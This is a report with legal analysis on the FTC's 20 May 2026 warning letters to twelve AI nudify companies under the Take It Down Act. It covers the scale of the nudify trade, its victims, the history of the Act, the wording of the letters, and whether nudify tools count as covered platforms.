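# The FTC's May 2026 warning letters to AI "nudify" companies under the Take It Down Act

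## Nudify tools, the Take It Down Act and the events of May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which are websites, apps or bots that use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. The letters concerned the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law on intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown. The Act requires many online platforms to give that person a process for requesting removal, and to take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) said the companies appeared to offer no such process. It urged them to comply immediately and warned of legal action, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

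The FTC is the US government's general consumer protection agency. It investigates businesses and brings civil cases against them, but it cannot send anyone to prison. Congress assigned it to enforce the Act's duties for platforms, so a letter from the FTC is about how a company runs its service, not about the user who uploads a classmate's photo.

### What a nudify tool does

Nudify tools require one photograph and no technical skill. On a typical site, the user uploads a picture of a clothed person, chooses from a menu how the result should look, and gets back a picture of the same person appearing naked. An image model trained on very large collections of pictures guesses what the clothing covers, so the result combines the person's real face with an invented body. An older technique, face-swapping, puts the person's face onto a body in an existing pornographic picture or video.

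Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) give the most careful description of these services in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. They collected the names of 24 sites from charities and from articles that rank such tools. Four had gone offline by the final data collection in July 2024, and they went through the other 20 page by page, from the landing page to the attempt to delete an account. Two researchers coded the first ten sites separately and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and one of them coded the rest.

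For ethical reasons, the researchers did not upload pictures of anyone, so they recorded what the sites advertise, not what they deliver. The difference may matter because some advertised services seem to be scams that never produce the promised picture, according to *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) in Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception.

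Of the 20 sites, 18 offered automatic undressing, and nine could also place the person in a sexual act. Ten stated in their terms of service that the user needs the consent of the person in the photo, and seven of those ten also mentioned consent as the user moved through the site. Gibson and colleagues found no site that checked for consent. Fourteen sites asked users to confirm that they were 18 or older. Only seven required the person in the photo to be an adult, and all seven put this requirement in their terms of service, where few users would see it.

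By mid-2025, a growing number of nudify sites could make short explicit videos, not just still pictures, from a single photo, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video and reach users*.

People can also get such pictures from general-purpose AI. The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. Users replied to women's photos with public requests that Grok undress or sexualise them. xAI limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added further safeguards on 14 January. In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London, counted over 428,000 posts asking for changes to women's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. About 15,000 of them were from March, when Grok appeared to have stopped producing what they asked for. Unlike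 xAI, the companies that received the FTC's letters of 20 May offer nudification as a service.

### How the sites earn money, and how large the trade is

Most sites let the visitor try something for free and then charge. In the 2024 sample, eight sites produced a free nude but blurred it or covered it with a large watermark until the user paid. The cheapest paid tier averaged $0.31 per image and ranged from $0.06 to $1.00. Four sites sold everything for one flat subscription, which averaged $16 a month. In 2026, ISD recorded prices of 10 to 50 cents per image, or roughly $10 to $20 a month, after one to five free attempts. These prices look much like the 2024 ones, although ISD writes that competition has driven prices down considerably.

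Eight of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues also had affiliate programmes, which paid other people to find customers. Those that published their rates paid 25% to 50% of the revenue from each new customer. One site in ISD's sample claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40%. If that is true, affiliates brought the site at least $6.5 million in sales. Five of the 20 sites in the Gibson study rented out their software, for $20 to $299, to anyone who wanted to open a similar site under another name, so counts of sites probably overstate the number of separate systems.

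Cryptocurrency was the most common payment method, accepted by 17 of the 20 sites, while eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. The sites also rely on ordinary technology companies. For *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a 2025 Indicator investigation, Lakatos reviewed 85 sites by hand and inspected their source code. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users log in with a Google account. Lakatos also estimated the trade's turnover to be in the millions, and believes this is the first such estimate. In 2026, ISD similarly found that the sites depend on a few providers, but saw no sign that these providers know what they are supporting.

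Several groups have tried to measure the audience for nudify tools. The earliest figure here is from a 2023 investigation by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. ISD cites that investigation for comparison. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) provides the late 2025 count.

| Source | Period | Sites | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, cited by ISD | One month in 2023 | 34 providers | Over 24 million unique visitors |
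| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 leading sites | Over 10 million visits |
| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 sites | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |
| ISD | December 2025 to February 2026 | Top 10 of the 181 | 161 million visits in three months |

These figures can't be read as a trend over time. The two ten-site counts are only a few months apart, but ISD's is about 54 million visits a month, five times Indicator's, most likely because the samples differ. Indicator tracks dedicated nudifiers, while ISD also counted face-swap sites, video generators and image editors that lack safeguards against this use, and some visitors to those sites presumably want something innocent. Adding up unique visitors across 181 sites may also count someone who uses three of them as three people. But ISD looked only at sites that ordinary search engines turn up, and it believes the full trade is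 substantially larger.

Nudify sites seem to receive tens of millions of visits a month, but how fast that traffic is growing is much less certain. Total traffic to the ten sites Indicator tracked rose only 4% in six months. Traffic to one of the ten more than doubled over about the same period, which suggests that more users were switching sites than arriving for the first time.

About half of the visits to ISD's top ten came from people who went directly to the address, and a quarter came from unpaid search results. Social media accounted for under 4%, but that was still 5.8 million visits in three months, led by YouTube (1.82 million) and X (1.3 million). Nudifiers have also continued to advertise on Meta's platforms, although Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, promised in June 2025 to crack down on their ads. Indicator counted more than 25,000 of these ads in 2025, and an audit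 published in early 2026 found at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December. The app stores seem to have done better. ISD easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but could no longer find them with the same searches in June.

### The people in the pictures

The nudify trade targets women. Nineteen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined specialised in undressing women, and 14 mentioned only "women" or "girls" in their text. In 2026, ISD found marketing copy that offered to undress "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends".

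At first the victims were mostly famous, and famous people are still targeted. In January 2024, one post with fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew over 45 million views on X within 17 hours (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025). The older face-swap software took considerable skill to use. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, describes how diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, removed that barrier. Indicator dates the change to 2023, when one photo and an internet connection became enough to target any woman, and girls in at least nine countries began to find out that male classmates had targeted them.

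ISD read requests for fake nudes in a collection of 109,972 posts from more than 30 platforms. Some users asked for pictures of their girlfriends, former girlfriends, sisters or cousins. One wanted to use images of a teacher to endanger her job. Sexual gratification was one motive, but ISD judges that control and public humiliation were more fundamental. Posts on open forums may be a poor guide to what the average customer wants, since people who use nudify sites privately don't post such requests.

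There are now both case counts and surveys of nudify tool use in schools. Indicator and *Wired* have mapped press reports of pupils who used the tools on others. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* lists 88 incidents in 28 countries. The count of 640 students is certainly too low, because many of the articles don't say how many victims there were.

The surveys disagree widely:

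- Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 young people. In Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025) the headline figure is about acquaintances. Education Week (2025) reported that the respondents were aged 13 to 20 and that 1 in 17 said they had been targets themselves.
- UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. From the answers they estimated that at least 1.2 million children had seen their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year, according to UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026). In some of the countries this came to 1 child in 25.
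- One in five respondents to a Save the Children survey in Spain, which Lakatos cites, said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them while they were minors.
- Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 36.3% said that someone had made a sexualised AI image of them without their consent, and 55.3% said that they had made at least one such image themselves, with or without consent.

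Steel's victim figure is about six times Thorn's. A year of growth could explain part of the gap, as could Steel's broader questions, which covered other image-making software as well as nudify tools, but neither seems enough to explain all of it. Steel calls the survey exploratory, and its sample is less than half the size of Thorn's. The two largest surveys suggest that roughly 4% to 6% of young people have been victims, and even that would mean one pupil in an ordinary classroom.

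The popular name for this kind of abuse, "revenge porn", fits these cases badly because it suggests a former partner who leaks a real picture out of spite. The girl whose classmate uploads her holiday photo has usually had no relationship with him, and she never took or sent an intimate picture. *Predictors of Proclivity, Enjoyment, and Acceptance of Non-Consensual Intimate-Image Distribution*, a study of Greek university students, avoids the term because it can also seem to blame the victim and lumps different behaviours together. It notes that perpetrators include acquaintances and strangers, and that some act for entertainment. The usual term in law and research is now nonconsensual intimate image (NCII), meaning a nude or sexual image, real or fake, that someone shares without the consent of the person shown.

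### The Take It Down Act

The Act began with a 2023 case in Aledo, Texas, in which a student took innocent photos of several high school classmates, used software to make them look nude, and posted the results on Snapchat from an anonymous account. The school district could not act because it had all happened off school grounds, and the parents could not get the local sheriff's office to act. After several months, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted Snapchat, and the company removed the pictures within an hour. Cruz introduced the bill in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota.

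This origin explains much of the law's design. The families in Aledo had no quick way to make the platform that hosted the pictures take them down. The complaint did not centre on the software that had made the pictures, and it is disputed whether the Act's duties for platforms apply to such software at all.

Congress needed two attempts to pass the bill. In September 2024 Senator Cory Booker blocked it, then worked with Cruz on amendments that specified which websites would have to answer removal requests, and became a co-sponsor. The Senate passed it that December. House leaders put it into a large spending package but then removed it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it on 13 February by unanimous consent, a procedure that needs no recorded vote as long as no senator objects. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican,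 sponsored it in the House, which approved it 409 to 2 on 28 April. First Lady Melania Trump had campaigned for the bill, and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

Despite those margins, the act faced some opposition outside Congress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other civil liberties groups supported its aim but warned that vague wording and bad-faith takedown requests could lead platforms to remove lawful material.

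The name of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) stands for "Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks". The Act has two main parts, with different targets and starting dates.

Section 2 makes it a federal offence to knowingly publish NCII, whether real or fake, with different conditions for images of adults and minors. Section 3 gave platforms one year from the Act's signing to set up a removal process and explain it to users in plain language. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC, rather than criminal prosecutors, enforces these platform requirements.

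The Act's criminal provisions applied immediately (National Law Review, 2026), so publishing a fake nude could be a federal crime from 19 May 2025. The first conviction came in April 2026. The removal process in Section 3 became binding on platforms only on 19 May 2026, the day before the FTC wrote to the nudify companies.

### Ten days in May 2026

The FTC's public steps around that deadline came close together:

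- 11 May: FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large technology companies to remind them of the deadline. The FTC named seven social media and messaging companies (Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat, Reddit, Pinterest and Discord), two dating companies (Match Group and Bumble), the web and photo hosts Automattic and SmugMug, and four of the biggest technology groups: Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Puts Tech Companies on Alert for Nonconsensual Images Law* (2026) covered the letters the same day.
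- 19 May: The FTC (2026) began to enforce Section 3 and opened a complaint site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov.
- 20 May: The FTC sent its letters to the 12 nudify companies.

People can use the complaint site to report a platform that has failed to act on a valid removal request or one that offers no way to make a request. The FTC raised the second problem in its warning letters the next day. A person filing a report names the platform, says where the image is and describes the attempt to get it removed. According to an FTC video, one report can cover up to five images on the same platform.

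Complaints to the site help the FTC see which platforms are breaking the law, but only the platforms can take images down, as the agency tells consumers. Victims should therefore write to the platform first and turn to the FTC if the image is still up after 48 hours, as the FTC's September alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), also advises.

The FTC sent the large companies a reminder eight days before the deadline, with no suggestion that they had done anything wrong. One day after the deadline, it told the nudify companies that they appeared to be in violation already. Some of the large companies also play a part in the nudify trade, as the figures on YouTube's and X's traffic and Meta's ads show. Section 3 requires platforms to remove intimate images on request, but it sets no rule for advertisements or links that lead to nudify tools.

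## What the warning letters say and what force they have

The FTC (2026) published the 20 May letter as a template, with blanks for the recipient's name, contact details and platform. The letter is about two pages long and came with a copy of the Act. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, signed it. His bureau investigates companies, but the commissioners who head the agency decide whether to bring a case. The letter therefore gives the view of senior staff and is not a decision of the Commission.

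### The text of the letter

Mufarrige starts with the FTC's authority, which rests on two laws. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Take It Down Act adds specific duties for platforms, and the FTC treats a breach of those duties as a breach of one of its own rules, which makes civil penalties possible.

He then explains that Section 3 binds "covered platforms". These are websites, apps and other online services that are open to the public and either mainly provide a forum for user content or publish, curate, host or make available NCII in the regular course of business.

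Mufarrige wrote that, based on information they had reviewed, FTC staff had "reason to believe" that the recipient was a covered platform and had failed to comply with the Act. The only violation he named was the lack of a process for people to request the removal of NCII that appears on the platform. He left open the possibility of others by introducing this one with the word "including" and adding that the letter was not a complete statement of the FTC's possible concerns.

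The timing helps explain why he named this violation. Section 3 had been binding for one day, so a platform that received a removal request on 19 May still had until 21 May to act on it, but a platform with no removal process was in breach from the first day. A missing process is also much easier to prove. Staff can check a public website for a removal form without waiting for a victim to come forward, whereas a case about late removal needs a valid request and proof that the image was still up two days later.

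Mufarrige qualified the accusation by writing that the letter "does not reflect a formal determination" of a violation, but he advised the recipient to comply immediately. He said that staff were monitoring the market and would take further action "as warranted", and he mentioned court injunctions and civil penalties. In a footnote, he cited a 2018 FTC case over the disclosure of intimate images as an example of what the agency can pursue under its general powers.

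The letter ends by asking the recipient to contact the FTC within 48 hours to discuss its plan for complying with the Act.

The FTC's deadline for replies is separate from the Act's 48-hour deadline for removing images. The reply deadline ran only once and expired on about 22 May, while the removal deadline starts afresh each time a platform receives a valid removal request. A company that answered the FTC on time could still break the Act later by leaving a reported image online. Ignoring the FTC's email would not have breached any deadline in the Act, although it would presumably have made an investigation more likely.

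### What the FTC left out

Mufarrige quoted both parts of the definition of a covered platform but did not say which one applied to the recipient. This left the FTC free to rely on either part. Because the two parts would need different evidence, a recipient who wanted to dispute the accusation would have had to guess which argument to answer.

The template also has no space for evidence about the particular site. The FTC says its warning letters typically explain why the company is receiving one and give examples of the problematic wording, but this template contains no examples. Unless staff added to the individual letters, all 12 companies received the same two-sentence accusation, apart from the name.

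Mufarrige also did not order anyone to stop offering a nudify tool. He never wrote that offering one is illegal, and the plan he asked to discuss was for complying with the Take It Down Act. A company could have dealt with the one violation he named by adding a working removal process, while continuing to sell fake nudes. He did tell recipients to "cease and desist any conduct that could violate these legal requirements", which include the general ban on unfair practices as well as the Act. A cautious lawyer might advise a client that this could cover the tool itself.

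The FTC has not publicly named the companies it wrote to, though it does name some recipients of other warning letters. Its online library of 792 letters, *Warning Letters*, includes entries under the recipient's name, such as one for a regenerative medicine clinic. The agency may have withheld the names to avoid advertising the tools, which would be sensible, but neither the template nor the FTC press release of 20 May gives a reason.

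Because the recipients are anonymous, however, someone who finds a fake nude of herself can't tell whether the site that made it has already received a warning. The hosting, login and payment companies these sites depend on can't use the FTC's list to decide which ones to drop. Journalists can't revisit the 12 sites to see whether anything has changed.

### How the press confused two sets of letters

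Some news reports made the 20 May letters look broader or stronger than they were. *FTC warns 12 major tech firms of violating Take It Down Act* (2026), from the cybersecurity news site The Record, named the wrong recipients. It reported that 12 firms had no removal process and that the FTC had sent them letters the week before. It listed the recipients as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and others, 15 in all. These were the companies that had received FTC Chairman Ferguson's 11 May reminder, which accused nobody of a violation.

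*FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026), in the American Bar Association's magazine, ABA Journal, reported that the FTC had warned 12 unnamed sites "to cease offering" nudify tools. It described the recipients correctly, but the template letter contains no demand to stop offering the tools.

JURIST, a legal news service, gave a more accurate account in *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). It distinguished between the two sets of letters and noted that the FTC had not named the 12 companies.

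The two texts differ considerably in tone. In the FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, the template for the 11 May reminders, Ferguson wrote only that a business meeting the definition "may fall under" the Act. He did not say that staff had looked at the recipient's service, and he set no deadline for a reply. Much of the letter is practical advice. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, pointed out that some of it gives the FTC's view "beyond the plain text of the statute", for example where Ferguson asked platforms to give each request an identifying number.

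So a large platform could disregard some of Ferguson's suggestions without breaking the Act. But if the nudify companies are covered platforms, the Act itself requires them to have a removal process, which is the point Mufarrige raised.

Several of the large companies responded publicly in Indicator's May 2026 article *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, saying they had supported the law and were committed to enforcing it. Cindy Southworth, Meta's head of women's safety, said the company had already been compliant for several months. That is Meta's own assessment, and Indicator found that the reporting route was not obvious on Instagram, where a small note at the bottom of the reporting screen led to a form outside the app. FTC staff apparently could not find even a form like this on the 12 nudify sites.

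### Where a warning letter stands among the FTC's powers

A warning letter is one of the mildest things the FTC can send to a company it suspects of breaking the law. The FTC describes such letters as "not formal enforcement actions" that may or may not lead to a case. To force a company to do something, the agency has to use other powers, which it sets out in a memo on its investigative and enforcement authority (FTC, 2025).

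To get information from an unwilling company, the Bureau of Consumer Protection uses a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over documents, give testimony or answer questions in writing. In a nudify case, the Bureau could use one to find out who owns the site, whether it stores the pictures it makes, and what happens when someone complains. The company can ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the Commission can ask a federal court to enforce it.

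The FTC opens a case by issuing a complaint within the agency, where an administrative law judge hears the evidence, or by filing one directly in federal court. Either way, the Commission must have "reason to believe" that someone is breaking or has broken the law. Mufarrige used the same phrase in the warning letter, but to describe the opinion of staff. The commissioners would have to reach that view themselves before the FTC could sue.

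| Document | Who is behind it | What it asks of the company | What can follow if the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of 11 May | FTC chairman | To comply by 19 May | The Act applies whether or not the company read the letter |
| Warning letter of 20 May | Director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection | To comply at once and contact staff within 48 hours | No penalty for silence, but possibly an investigation or a case |
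| Civil investigative demand | Commission | Documents, testimony or written answers | A federal court can order the company to comply |
| Complaint | Commission | To answer the charges before a judge | An order or injunction and, in some cases, civil penalties |

The FTC can't fine a company on its own authority and has to ask a federal court for civil penalties. The figure in the warning letters is therefore the most a court could impose for each violation if the FTC won its case, and receiving a letter did not oblige a company to pay anything.

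The letters may still have one direct legal use, as evidence of what a company knew. To obtain civil penalties under the FTC Act for breaking an FTC rule, the FTC must show that the company knew the rule prohibited its conduct, or should have known from the circumstances. A company that received an email explaining Section 3, with the full Act attached, would find it hard to claim it didn't know. But the FTC would need to prove that the email reached the people who run the site, which may not be easy if it had only a contact address from a web page.

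### How often companies comply

The FTC says that recipients of its warning letters "overwhelmingly" take quick steps to correct the problem, and that a letter is often the fastest and most effective remedy. It gives no percentage and does not explain how it checks. Kelley Drye's *FTC Sends Warning Letters on Disclosures*, a law firm's note, describes a similar claim about an earlier round of letters on small print in advertisements. FTC staff had asked those advertisers to report what they had done or planned to do, and the agency, again judging its own work, afterwards called the response "extremely positive".

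Even if both claims are right, they are weak evidence about nudify companies. The FTC's general claim is about companies that correct "problematic advertising or marketing language", including sellers of supposed COVID-19 treatments. Changing a claim on a web page takes an afternoon, but a nudify company would have to set up a process for removal requests, read them and act on them within two days. An advertiser with a known brand has a reputation to protect and an address where the FTC can find it. A nudify company would reveal something about who runs the site just by replying to the FTC.

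However, a company that wanted to look compliant could easily put up a removal form, and many of these sites already publish rules they do not enforce, such as the consent requirements in their terms of service. If the letters had any effect on the 12 companies, a removal page that nobody monitors seems at least as likely as a working process. The FTC could tell the two apart only by testing the page or hearing from people who had used it.

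### What has happened since May

JURIST reported in May that no statement from any of the 12 companies was immediately available. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no later statement, and no report that any of the companies had closed or added a removal page because of its letter. They also found no further round of warning letters about the Act and no suit under Section 3.

This silence is hard to interpret because much of the process is confidential. Investigations and replies to warning letters are generally not public, and the FTC says it will not comment on whether a recipient has been in touch or what it said. The public therefore cannot tell whether any of the 12 companies replied by 22 May. Closures would also be weak evidence of the letters' effect, since some nudify sites went offline before the Act existed.

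The FTC has continued to say that it is enforcing the law. In a May 2026 post for businesses, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, FTC staff wrote that the agency was "actively monitoring compliance, investigating violations, and holding platforms accountable". This suggests that investigations were under way, but doesn't indicate who was being investigated. The latest public step on Section 3 seems to be the FTC's 23 September alert, which invited complaints about platforms. The FTC may be preparing a case, but it could also have issued the alert without planning one.

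The FTC did go to court in October over a related abuse, sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release intimate images unless the victim pays or does what they demand. It sued the operator of a service for sextortion victims, alleging that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks (FTC, 2026). A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities at the FTC's request. The case was about deceptive marketing, so it didn't enforce the removal duties. But it shows that the FTC can get a court to stop a business while a case goes on, which a warning letter can't do.

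Supporters of the Act were more positive about its first weeks. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group, said emphatically that the Act was being enforced. The group had briefed the FTC on enforcement a few weeks before the letters went out. But its strongest examples, the first conviction under the Act and the seizure of two web domains that had spread fake sexual images, came from criminal law enforcement. The Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security carried out the seizures. In NCOSE's account, the FTC's part consisted of the two sets of letters and the complaint site.

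### The worry about selective enforcement

Some critics expected the FTC to enforce Section 3 unevenly even before it sent the first warning letter. In CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had criticised the bill, said she was "very concerned" about the agency's ability to "fairly enforce this law". She was partly worried about capacity. She said the FTC had never regulated content moderation and would need staff and technology comparable to those of the largest social media companies to do it at this scale.

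Even an unbiased agency enforces selectively when it is short of staff, because it can pursue only a few of the many platforms. Other critics think the FTC's present leadership would choose its targets for political reasons. A June 2026 post on the technology blog Techdirt attacked the agency for suing a transgender health nonprofit. A month earlier, a federal court had found that the FTC's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. The post is openly hostile to the FTC. The case does not involve intimate images, so it is relevant to Section 3 only as evidence of how the agency might use a new power over online content.

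The FTC does not seem to have replied to this criticism directly. The closest it came was Ferguson's statement, which CyberScoop also printed, that the agency stood ready to "monitor compliance, investigate violations, and enforce" the Act, and that protecting the vulnerable was a top priority. Ferguson promised active enforcement but did not address Branum's question of whether the FTC would be fair.

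The FTC's actions so far provide a better defence. It sent the same reminder to 15 companies, including direct competitors, and sent the harsher letter only to services that, according to staff, had no removal process. Anyone could check whether a named site has such a process, and the distinction has no obvious political slant. The courts are a further safeguard, because the FTC would have to persuade a judge before any platform paid a penalty.

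The court safeguard is weaker than it looks, though. Branum argued that no lawyer would advise a platform to risk the maximum penalty over one disputed post. If she is right, the FTC can influence what platforms remove without going to court, perhaps with just a letter or a phone call. This is a serious concern for a social network that carries political speech but much less of one for a company whose product is fake nudes, so the letters of 20 May are a poor test of whether the FTC will be even-handed.

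It is also hard to tell how the FTC chose which companies to warn. It wrote to 12 companies, while ISD had counted 181 sites. One company may run several sites, and some of the 181 may not fall under the Act, but the agency probably passed over many services that also had no removal process. It may have picked the biggest, the ones with a working email address, or the ones that appeared most often in complaints. Neither the letter nor the press release explains the choice, and as long as the names are secret, nobody outside the agency can compare the companies that got a letter with those that did not.

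## Whether a nudify tool is a "covered platform"

FTC staff accused the 12 companies of having no removal process, but only a covered platform needs one. If a nudify tool falls outside that definition, its operator has no duties under Section 3, whatever other laws it may be breaking. The definition fits a social network much more easily than a site that makes one picture for one customer, and no court seems to have ruled on whether a nudify tool is covered.

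### The definition and its exclusions

Section 4(3) of the Act defines a covered platform as a website, online service, online application or mobile application that serves the public and passes at least one of two tests. The test names below are informal.

- The forum test: the service "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", which can be anything from a message or a picture to a game.
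- The NCII-business test: it is in the service's "regular course of trade or business" to "publish, curate, host, or make available content of nonconsensual intimate visual depictions".

The word "primarily" appears only in the forum test. A service can therefore meet the NCII-business test even if intimate images are a small part of what it offers, as long as it deals in them regularly. According to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq, the definition applies to each service, not to the company as a whole. A company that mainly sells holiday photo filters would still need a removal process for a separate nudify app.

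Most nudify sites easily meet the requirement that a covered platform serve the public. In its 2026 note *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down?*, the law firm Reed Smith asks whether a platform still serves the public if it charges for membership or restricts users by age. Most nudify sites let any visitor try the tool and then sell to anyone who pays, so a court is unlikely to accept that a paywall takes them outside the definition.

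The Act excludes three kinds of service:

- providers of broadband internet access
- electronic mail
- services that consist primarily of content the provider has preselected, where any chat, comment or interactive feature is incidental to that content, directly related to it or dependent on it.

In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, law professor Miers (2025) thinks Congress designed the exclusions to protect businesses such as online retailers, streaming services and news sites with comment sections. In The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, law student Minhua Li objects that the exclusions leave potentially harmful sites with preselected content outside the law.

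Li's objection is only partly right. The exclusion for preselected content begins with "Except as provided in" and a reference to the NCII-business test. According to a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review, a service that regularly deals in NCII can't use this exclusion. A site that regularly shows fake nudes is therefore still a covered platform, even if its owner picks every image. Li's point holds for a site that shows such images only occasionally.

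A nudify tool's provider would have trouble claiming the exclusion for preselected content anyway, because it can't preselect a picture that doesn't exist until a user asks for it.

### The argument the FTC has not spelled out

In its template letter, the FTC (2026) referred to NCII "appearing on the platform" but didn't explain how it got there. The agency's press release describes the recipients only as companies whose tools let people create such images. To get from there to a covered platform under the NCII-business test, the FTC would need an argument roughly like this:

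1. The tool is an online service that serves the public.
2. The pictures it makes are intimate visual depictions of identifiable people.
3. Those people did not consent.
4. By giving the pictures to its users, the service publishes, curates, hosts or makes them available.
5. It does this in the regular course of its business.

The FTC could instead rely on the forum test, but it would have to show that the pictures are user-generated and that the service is mainly a forum for such content. It wouldn't need to prove anything about consent to establish that the platform is covered.

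### Whether a fake nude is an "intimate visual depiction"

The Act takes its definition of an intimate visual depiction from a 2022 law that lets victims sue the person who disclosed their images. The definition includes the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus and post-pubescent female nipple, as well as sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. Realistic full nudes meet this definition but pictures of people in swimwear or underwear don't, so a tool that produced only those pictures would fall outside the NCII-business test, even if they were humiliating.

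It is also unclear whether Section 3 covers pictures made with AI. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress, points out that the Act's criminal part has separate offences for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while Section 3 mentions only the first. Courts usually presume that different terms mean different things. On that reasoning, Section 3 might cover only real images, and a tool that produces only fakes would have nothing it was required to remove.

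The same analysis answers this argument. The Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction made by technological means, so a forgery is one type of intimate visual depiction. The criminal part also uses "authentic" in the headings of the offences that concern real images, which would be unnecessary if "intimate visual depiction" already excluded fakes.

This second reading is much more convincing. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Report 119-82* (2025), which accompanied the House version of the bill, says NCII includes realistic computer-generated images of real people and that AI had left a gap in existing protections. The FTC also tells businesses that Section 3 covers digital forgeries. The law's full name includes the word "deepfakes," and it would be strange if it gave victims of deepfakes no right to have them removed.

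### Whether the user or the model makes the picture

The Act doesn't define "user-generated". On a nudify site, the user supplies the photo and chooses the result, but the company's model generates the nude image. Either the user or the company could plausibly count as the one who generated it.

When people began using Grok to undress women, Elon Musk, who owns X, treated users as responsible. He warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Will Musk’s Grok Be Held Accountable*. Mary Anne Franks, the law professor who drafted the first model criminal law on NCII in 2013, disagrees. She argues in The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm* that a chatbot that turns a prompt into a sexual image is a co-creator and no longer a passive intermediary.

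Franks was discussing Section 230, the law that shields online services from many claims over content supplied by others, not the definition of a covered platform. Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write Section 230, likewise says in Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass* that it doesn't protect a chatbot like Grok. But their view complicates matters for the FTC, because if the company's model is a creator of the picture, the picture looks less like user-generated content and the forum test becomes harder to meet.

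If a nudify company argues that its users make the pictures and it only provides software, it helps its Section 230 defence but concedes that the pictures are user-generated, which is half of the forum test.

The other half, the forum requirement, is probably a bigger obstacle for the FTC. In ordinary English, a forum is a place where people post things for others to see. A page that shows an image only to the person who requested it has no other participants, so it wouldn't be a forum even if a court decided that the user had made the entire image. The FTC has a better chance with the NCII-business test, which doesn't depend on who made the image.

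### What it means to publish, host or make available

The Act does not define any of the four verbs in the NCII-business test. The Congressional Research Service discusses the first, "publish", in connection with the criminal offence. A court would probably start from the word's ordinary meaning. One dictionary defines it as "to make generally known", and one court has defined it as "to disseminate to the public". Under either definition, someone who sends an intimate image to one person by email or direct message may not have published it.

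Some authority supports a wider meaning. At least one federal court treated Twitter's direct messaging as publishing activity, but that case concerned a different section of the Communications Act, and the appeals court upheld the result on other grounds. In a criminal case, a judge who found the word ambiguous might apply the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about how far a criminal law reaches in the defendant's favour. A nudify company couldn't count on that rule in an FTC case, because Section 3 is a civil provision.

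If sending a private message to one person isn't publishing, then showing a picture to the customer who ordered it probably isn't either, because the public hasn't received it. "Curate" doesn't help the FTC much either, since it suggests selecting or arranging a collection. That leaves the FTC with "host" and "make available".

Hosting normally means keeping material on a server so that someone can retrieve it. A site that saves each user's results probably hosts them, even if only that user can see them, just as a web storage company hosts private files. A site that deletes each picture immediately after delivering it has a good argument that it hosts nothing. Miers notes that the Act doesn't specify how the removal duties apply to services that don't host content in the traditional sense.

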